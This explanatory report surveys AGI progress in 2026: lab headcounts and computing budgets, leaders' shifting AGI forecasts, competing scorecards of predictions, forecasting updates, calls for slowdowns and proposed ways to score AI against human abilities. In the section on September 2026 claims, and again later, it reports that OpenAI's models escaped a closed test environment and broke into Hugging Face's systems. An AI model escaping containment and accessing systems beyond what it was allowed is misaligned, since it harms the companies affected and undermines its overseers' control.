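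Individual employees are in a weaker position. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said that talking to METR was his job.

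Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a good reason to talk to an outside tester and still pass on something that company rules protect, such as details of an unreleased model. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the three disclosed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people in other jobs. Even if the dismissals were fair, they could make colleagues more reluctant to speak. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow may say nothing to outside testers, even when they would be permitted to speak.

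### Why headcount is a weak sign of progress

The number of employees is not a good measure of progress. Meta's lab had far more employees than DeepSeek in 2025 but was not far ahead of it. Meta cut about 600 jobs that October, and Alexandr Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

Computing power matters at least as much as people, so a lab that doubles its computing can speed up its research a great deal without hiring anyone. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $637 billion on computing over several years, or about $120 million for each employee. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). That was more than $8 million for each of the roughly 4,000 employees it had at the end of the year.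 Even if all of them had cost as much as the staff in London, about two thirds of the money would have gone on other things.

AI agents further weaken the link between a lab's headcount and its research output, because they now do some of the research. Kavukcuoglu said in November 2026 that AI models were helping to build Google's next models and speeding up their development, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). A lab could keep the same number of researchers for a year and still get much more done. Its headcount might even rise for reasons unrelated to research, since a company with more customers needs more sales and support staff.

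If AI agents take over more of the research, researchers who object to a lab's plans will also have less bargaining power, because the lab will be able to lose more of its researchers and carry on.

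## How close do the organisations say they are, and how accurate have their forecasts been?

Most leaders of the large Western labs now expect AGI, as each of them defines it, between 2027 and 2029. In September 2026 Brockman said it had probably already arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That autumn, many of the people making these forecasts also asked for AI development to slow down. AI has improved faster on tests than almost anyone predicted, but several famous predictions that it would replace workers or outthink every human did not come true by their deadlines.

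### What the leaders have predicted

| Leader | Earlier claim | Later claim | What the later claim is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in five to ten years (2025) | AGI in two to three years (October 2026) | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 (2011) | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% (November 2026) | Minimal AGI, the mental abilities of an ordinary person |
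| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "confident we know how to build AGI" (January 2025) | AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term" (around the start of September 2026) | No definition given |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | AGI "within the next couple years" (April 2026) | "we are now in the AGI era" (3 September 2026) | No definition given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI as early as 2026 (October 2024) | Powerful AI perhaps one to two years away (January 2026) | AI that outperforms leading experts in most fields |
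| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (2024) | The same by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest (January 2026) | AI smarter than any single person |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | AGI in two, five or ten years (2024) | None known | No definition given |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the earlier forecasts by Hassabis and Musk, among others. Kanchwala reports Hassabis's new estimate and quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports Legg's estimate.

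The forecast dates have moved closer together. In 2025 Hassabis's forecast put AGI between 2030 and 2035, and it now puts it in 2028 or 2029. Musk and Amodei started with earlier dates, then pushed them back by a year or more as those dates approached. But the leaders agree less than the dates suggest, because they are forecasting different things. Legg and Musk give similar dates, but Legg expects a system that can think about as well as an ordinary adult, while Musk expects one that is smarter than everybody.

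Legg has been the most consistent, keeping to roughly the same date for 15 years. But his 2011 forecast of an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years was too early. The first system that clearly resembled his description was probably DeepMind's Gato in 2022, which could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Liang's range is so wide that his forecast is unlikely to be proved wrong before 2034.

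Altman has moved away from the term AGI. In January 2025 he said it had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He preferred OpenAI's five-level scale, and noted that some people would call each of the levels AGI. *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) reports that he told CNBC that August it was "not a super useful term". By the end of the year he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

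### The claims of September 2026

In an interview with the podcast *Sources* shortly before the Astra launch, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, he also explained that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and delayed a large training run in response to a security incident, after its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

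OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

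Brockman was vaguer about whether this was an official claim. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. That claim is very hard to disprove because it covers three models and lets each listener choose the threshold. He could instead have argued that Astra met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

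Brockman did argue that Astra can be used more broadly than earlier agents. He told Stratechery that for the past two years developers had needed to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI agent to use, and many programs offered no way to connect. Astra can look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can use any program that a person can. In April he had described the coming AGI as uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, according to StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Astra is a big step towards that, but it is less clear that it gets there, since it failed more than a quarter of the tasks in a test of computer use, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Franzen.

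When Stratechery's interviewer asked about learning after training, Brockman said that written notes are good enough if the system adapts to its users' needs. He added that notes worked far better than anyone had expected two years earlier.

Although Altman dismissed the term AGI and Brockman used it, Siegler noticed that both men were already describing its arrival as a moment people would recognise in hindsight, which let them suggest that AGI had come without having to show it. He concluded that AGI is a marketing term and that Brockman was simply using it as one.

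On Sunday 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips that trained Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He said OpenAI had used 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and promised that 400,000 more were coming. He had deleted an earlier post that gave the number used as 300,000, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. By Roytburg's count, this was the third time Huang had declared AGI. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that definition in September, and nobody had shown that Astra could do it. TechSpot reported that he had also called AGI a senseless milestone on an earnings call covering the quarter to August.

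### The replies

Marcus (2026) responded to Brockman on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive and was pleased with how it solved unfamiliar puzzle games. For each game, it recorded the positions of objects and the effect of each control in shorthand, then planned from those notes. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed explicit models of this kind. But he said that doing well on puzzles did not prove AGI, and that nobody yet knew how reliably Astra could do this elsewhere. ARC Prize, the organisation that ran the puzzle test, also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

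Marcus was much harsher about Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions" and of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The research firm Forrester quotes these remarks in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but criticises Marcus's own standard for AGI in turn. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed ten tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Forrester argues that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. This is a good objection to one task, writing a screenplay good enough to win an Oscar, which almost no adult could do. It does not apply to some of the others, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours.

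Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. He was predicting that testers would find a failure, not reporting one. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI until researchers have a more stable definition. She said that OpenAI's Charter relies on a value judgement about which work is economically valuable, and that its other description of AGI, "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans, at what, or with what tools.

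Goertzel, who had tried Astra, told Musser that it did nothing he could not do on his own, but did it faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics, so an ordinary user would find this a high standard. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had given GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, the simpler task of moving his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Because he used the earlier model, his experience is only weak evidence about Astra.

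Some of the most impressive evidence from that month also came from a different system. Within days of these claims, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra only helped to check it. A company can have one model that makes discoveries and another that operates software without having a single model that does both.

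### Hassabis's Einstein test

Hassabis would look for scientific discovery rather than skill with software. His Einstein Test, as Kanchwala reports it, requires a system with only the knowledge of 1911 to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

By 1911 physicists had most of the ideas they needed for general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity, a theory of space and time that left out gravity, in 1905. In 1907 he realised that someone in a closed box could not tell whether gravity was pulling them down or the box was accelerating upwards. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. But nobody had realised that matter curves space and time, or found the equations that describe how. Examiners could check any equations a system proposed against the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers already knew was turning by about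 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. General relativity accounts for the difference.

Other accounts of the test put the cut-off at around 1900. This would make it much harder, because the system would also have to discover special relativity.

Nobody can give the test to an existing model like Astra or Gemini, because their training data describes Einstein's work. A lab would have to train a new model on old books and journals, and remove every later preface or footnote that hinted at the answer. That would leave far less text than today's models are trained on, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data. The examiners would also have to word the question carefully, because asking for a theory of gravity that fits with special relativity would give away one of Einstein's insights, that this was the problem to work on.

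That is also how the test differs from AI's recent successes in mathematics. People had already posed the Navier–Stokes problem and agreed on what would count as a solution, whereas Hassabis wants evidence that a system can come up with a new way of seeing a subject. A system that passed might still be hopeless at understanding a joke or planning a holiday. Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is meant to be general.

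### Two scorecards with opposite results

Two attempts to grade AI forecasts in autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. AI Forecast Ledger, by contrast, had settled five predictions by 4 September 2026, four of which had failed.

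Todd mainly looked at test scores and revenue:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
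| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were more optimistic than most people's but still far too low. He thinks one reason is that he expected scores to rise by a steady number of points, when early progress on these tests is closer to multiplying by a steady factor. If a model's score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding the same number of points again gives 6%, but doubling again gives 8%, which would be a better guess. The gap between the two methods grows quickly. He had also been unsure in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up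 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger are very different, and four of them failed. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Musk said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman said agents might join the workforce that year. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was correct.

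By its own description, the website records "the loudest public predictions about AI", and extreme predictions usually get more attention than modest ones, such as an expert's forecast that a test score will reach 32%. The sample is also only five predictions, so one more judged correct would have doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%.

The way the website settles predictions adds to the effect, because a prediction that something will happen by a certain year can fail only by naming too early a date. Suppose ten people each predict that AI will reach some milestone by the end of a different year, from 2025 to 2034, and it happens in 2029. In 2026, only the first prediction has reached its deadline, and it has failed, so the failure rate is 100%. When the milestone arrives in 2029, "by 2029" and "by 2034" both count as right, although the second was five years too late. Todd compared forecasts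 with the actual numbers, so he could catch mistakes in both directions.

The Olympiad prediction comes from a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano had given the gold medal a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. The website records a success for Yudkowsky, although he was betting only that the medal was likelier than Christiano thought. It records no failure for the many people who had expected the medal much later.

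The two scorecards also cover different subjects. AI Forecast Ledger judged Hinton's prediction by the number of radiologists, which rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. The increase is good evidence that AI did not replace radiologists, but it does not show whether the software could read scans better than they could, because hospitals also need them for other work and somebody has to take responsibility for a diagnosis. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. Together, the two records suggest that AI gains abilities faster than most people expect but changes workplaces more slowly than the companies' leaders say.

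Todd's choice of evidence is not neutral either, because progress is likely to be fastest on well-known tests, where labs work hard to raise their scores. His forecast that leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 also looks too optimistic.

Neither scorecard can show whether the leaders are right about AGI, because almost none of those forecasts has reached its deadline. But Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months. If the same held for Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, AGI would take two to nine years, arriving between late 2028 and late 2035. That range covers most of his 2025 forecast. Todd's rule of thumb comes from short-term predictions, though, and may not hold for longer ones.

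### What investors expect

Investors did not react as though AGI had arrived. On the first trading day after Huang's announcement, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, according to Roytburg. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15%, but that could simply mean OpenAI had a better product.

Halperin thinks share prices are a poor guide, because AGI might enrich unlisted companies or lead to competition that wipes out profits. He looks instead at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more to attract their money. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates. If growth rose from 2% a year to the 10% that Altman and Amodei sometimes talk about, real rates should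 rise by about eight points.

Real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres. Astra's release made almost no difference to them. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, found that long-term rates have on average fallen slightly around major model releases, which suggests that investors were disappointed. But Halperin says markets mostly reflect what the general public believes, and Todd found that the public was among the groups that had underestimated AI the most.

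### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became well known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group has changed its forecasts several times since. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

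The forecasts changed much more in the November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task, which is close to Amodei's powerful AI.

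Their main reason is a report by the testing nonprofit METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that about 80% of this speed-up was due to AI doing some of the work. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast. (If the causes multiply, the figure is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74.) Under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

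They then extended the trend in several ways. One method, based on how well AI judges which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Another, based on researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, gives mid-2028. Their full model also allows for faster AI speeding up the next round of research. Among the versions of that model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

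These methods are less independent than they look, because several use information from Anthropic and most assume that the recent speed-up is real. METR said Anthropic's overall pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI itself would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would make the case for 2027 much weaker. The authors published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. The forecast also applies only if no one deliberately slows AI development by much, though the authors want companies and governments to slow it.

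### Bold claims and calls to slow down

Company leaders have reasons to say that AGI is close, since saying so helps them attract money and staff. Huang sells more chips if every company thinks the race is nearly over. A failed prediction usually does a leader little harm, as Musk's record shows. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast wrong, and Todd found that the leaders were more accurate than forecasters with no commercial interest in AGI. The leaders can also see unreleased models, which most other forecasters cannot.

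The calls for a slower pace are harder to explain as salesmanship. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, with the support of Altman, Hassabis and Musk. In November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a headline that described their proposal as Anthropic's call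 "minus the details".

One reading is that the leaders sincerely believe very powerful AI is near and are frightened of building it badly, but will not slow down alone. This fits what several of them wrote privately or said long before they had much to protect. Legg, for example, was warning about AI in 2011, when DeepMind had no product. Brockman told Stratechery that safety and related work were now almost the bottleneck in development, which is unlikely to be a sales pitch.

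David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*, meaning that established companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. A company with thousands of employees can afford inspectors and risk assessments much more easily than a new competitor. A compulsory wait would also protect whichever lab was already ahead. The agreement among rivals is consistent with this reading, since all the established labs would gain from keeping others out. Sacks has his own interests, as an investor and as an adviser to a government that has mostly opposed regulating AI.

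Both could be true, because people can sincerely favour rules that also suit them. A leader loses little by supporting a slowdown that applies to everyone, so it is more revealing when a lab slows down on its own. OpenAI delayed its large training run, though only after its models broke into another company. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model and adopted a 14-day waiting period for AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger. These delays cost money and are some evidence of sincerity. But 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require, which suggests Anthropic will accept only a small disadvantage while its rivals are free to continue.

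## Can progress be scored against human abilities?

Researchers can give an AI system tests like those that psychologists give people, but they disagree about how to turn the results into a measure of progress towards AGI. Google DeepMind published a scale of levels in 2023, but included no tests. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a percentage score, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%. In 2026 Google DeepMind published a plan to compare AI systems with a large sample of people. Today's models are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others, so their overall scores depend heavily on how examiners count their weakest abilities.

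### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg, sorted AI systems on a grid. One axis is performance compared with people, and the other is generality, or breadth.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
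| 2. Competent | The median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | The top 10% of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, which makes images | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | The top 1% of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

"Skilled" means the comparison is with people who have the relevant ability. For example, the examiners would compare a system's written English with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English.

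A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed the chatbots as "Emerging AGI".

"Levels of AGI" does not propose a test. It leaves open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass, though it says the share would probably be very high but not 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100 would be Competent AGI if the pass mark were 80, but still Emerging AGI if it were 90. The paper is clearer that a claim can be rejected by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. It also says testers should keep adding new tasks, much as Legg would have teams search for weak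 points before he accepted that a system was minimal AGI.

The grid also has only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* reports this criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which proposes five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. An assistant that can do all of a company's accounting, legal and customer service work is much broader than AlphaFold but narrower than a person, and the grid has no column for it.

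### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition that people could test. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people a variety of tests and seeing which results correlated. People who are good at one kind of memory test, for example, tend to be good at similar ones. The theory groups such narrow skills into broad abilities, with general intelligence at the top.

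The researchers adapted ten broad abilities for AI and gave each one up to ten points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
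| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or describe a real event without inventing details | 4 | 4 |
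| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches another one after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points come from narrower abilities. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), and no marks for adaptation. The researchers illustrate adaptation with a card-sorting test, in which a person has to work out an unstated sorting rule when told only whether each choice was right.

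GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, a third of them in vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. But GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, and those three domains account for 23 of the 43 points it still lacked.

Adam Khoja, one of the researchers, wrote in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), co-authored with Hiscott, that he expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. For example, GPT-5 scored about 71% on part of a spatial reasoning test, up from 44% for an OpenAI model released the year before, while people averaged 89%. But he thought long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

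A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. The score rose by roughly 12 points a year in the two and a half years or so between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace a model would pass 95% in late 2028. But two models are a weak basis for a trend, and the remaining points may be harder to gain. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its published score of 57% is a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can score a newer model, because Hendrycks and colleagues published descriptions of the tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also means two examiners can give the same model different scores.

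Examiners would probably disagree most about memory, where one might give Astra several points for its notes and another might give it none. An agent that saves notes could remember yesterday's shopping list, which is one of the sample tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues do not regard such methods as real long-term memory. They use the word "contortion" for making up for a model's poor memory by keeping a very long text in view or searching a database, and they argue that this approach fails in work that builds up over days or weeks.

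### Which average suits the word "general"?

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which adds the ten scores and divides by ten, so the system gets 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so the single zero would reduce the system's overall score to 0%.

| Score in the tenth domain, with 100% in the other nine | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
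|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A system that scored 90% in all ten domains would have the same average as one that scored 100% in nine and zero in memory storage, but it would be much more useful because it could retain what it learned. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total.

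Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one ability should not make up for the lack of another. He uses a family of averages:

*M* = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and below 0, low scores pull the result down even more. Fourati averages the results for values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score then drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (he starts from a slightly higher figure) to 24%.

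These numbers are less exact than they look. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0% because one of its scores is zero, but Fourati replaces that zero with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. He also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on a difficult puzzle benchmark, but percentages on unrelated scales can match by chance.

The arithmetic mean is a reasonable measure of how much of the human range a system covers. The geometric mean better shows whether a system lacks anything important, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether it is general. However, the geometric mean is too sensitive near zero. In the table, the overall score jumps from 0% to 63% when the system's memory score rises from zero to just above zero.

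A minimum score for each domain would avoid this problem. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similar rule, under which a system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family of tests is above a threshold. With a minimum of 50%, GPT-4 would have passed two of the ten domains and GPT-5 five. Somebody still has to choose the minimum and decide which domains need one. A deaf adult who scores zero for auditory processing is still generally intelligent, so a machine probably shouldn't have to hear either. There is a stronger case for requiring a minimum for learning, because it is much harder to think of a generally intelligent person who cannot learn anything new.

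All these methods give the same score to a system with full marks in every domain, so the choice of average affects how far away AGI seems but not the score that defines it. The choice does matter for Khoja's forecast, which sets the threshold at 95%. One part of memory storage, worth four points, includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later. A system could lack that part completely and still score 96%, so it would count as AGI by Khoja's threshold while repeating mistakes that a user had already corrected.

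### Comparing AI with a sample of people

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, but a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten domains, which few educated adults have. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind complain that earlier tests of AGI lack robust comparisons with people and don't cover the whole of human thinking. Their own list also has ten parts, which they call faculties:

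- Perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning.
- Generation, which means producing speech, text and actions.
- Metacognition, or knowing about one's own thinking, such as recognising that one is unsure.
- Executive functions, which include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.
- Problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several of the other faculties.

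Burnell's ten faculties give more weight to some abilities than Hendrycks and colleagues do. For example, social cognition is one of the ten, whereas understanding what other people know is worth only two points out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

The method has three stages:

1. Examiners test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that no developer can train a model on them, and an independent organisation checks the tasks and the results.
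2. A large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Their results are the human baseline.
3. The examiners work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile, such as better than 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning.

Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into a total, so they don't have to choose an average. They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would be above it in all ten (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). The real proportion would be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but most people would still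 fail. A system could therefore miss this standard and have no more weaknesses than an ordinary person.

The profiles they published in March 2026 were of imaginary systems, because several of the faculties did not yet have good tests. To get some, Google held a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Burnell and colleagues asked for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and gave entrants a month to build them and try them on leading models. They offered $200,000 in prizes and planned to announce the winners on 1 June. Even excellent entries would supply only part of the first stage, and recruiting a representative sample of adults and testing them in ten faculties is a much bigger job.

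### Do human faculties suit machines?

However, tests designed for people may measure something different in a machine. A person has to remember a list of made-up words to put them in order, but a language model can look back at the words in its input, so the task hardly tests its memory. Tests can also combine abilities that are separate in machines. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. Someone who saw only the picture results might have concluded that the models reasoned badly, when they actually had trouble seeing.

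The theory behind the ten-domain score also relies on the fact that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, which is why a single intelligence score is useful for describing a person. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so a model's high score in one domain is a much less reliable guide to its scores in the others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using what psychologists have learned about measuring it.

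Burnell and colleagues accept much of the objection. They think some human faculties probably won't matter for AI, and that AI has abilities people lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it. They judge a system only by what it accomplishes, so it doesn't have to work the way a human mind does. They also admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

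A checklist of human abilities is a sensible way to look for gaps in a system meant to match human breadth. It is less useful for explaining why a machine fails or predicting what it will do next.

### Is breadth enough?

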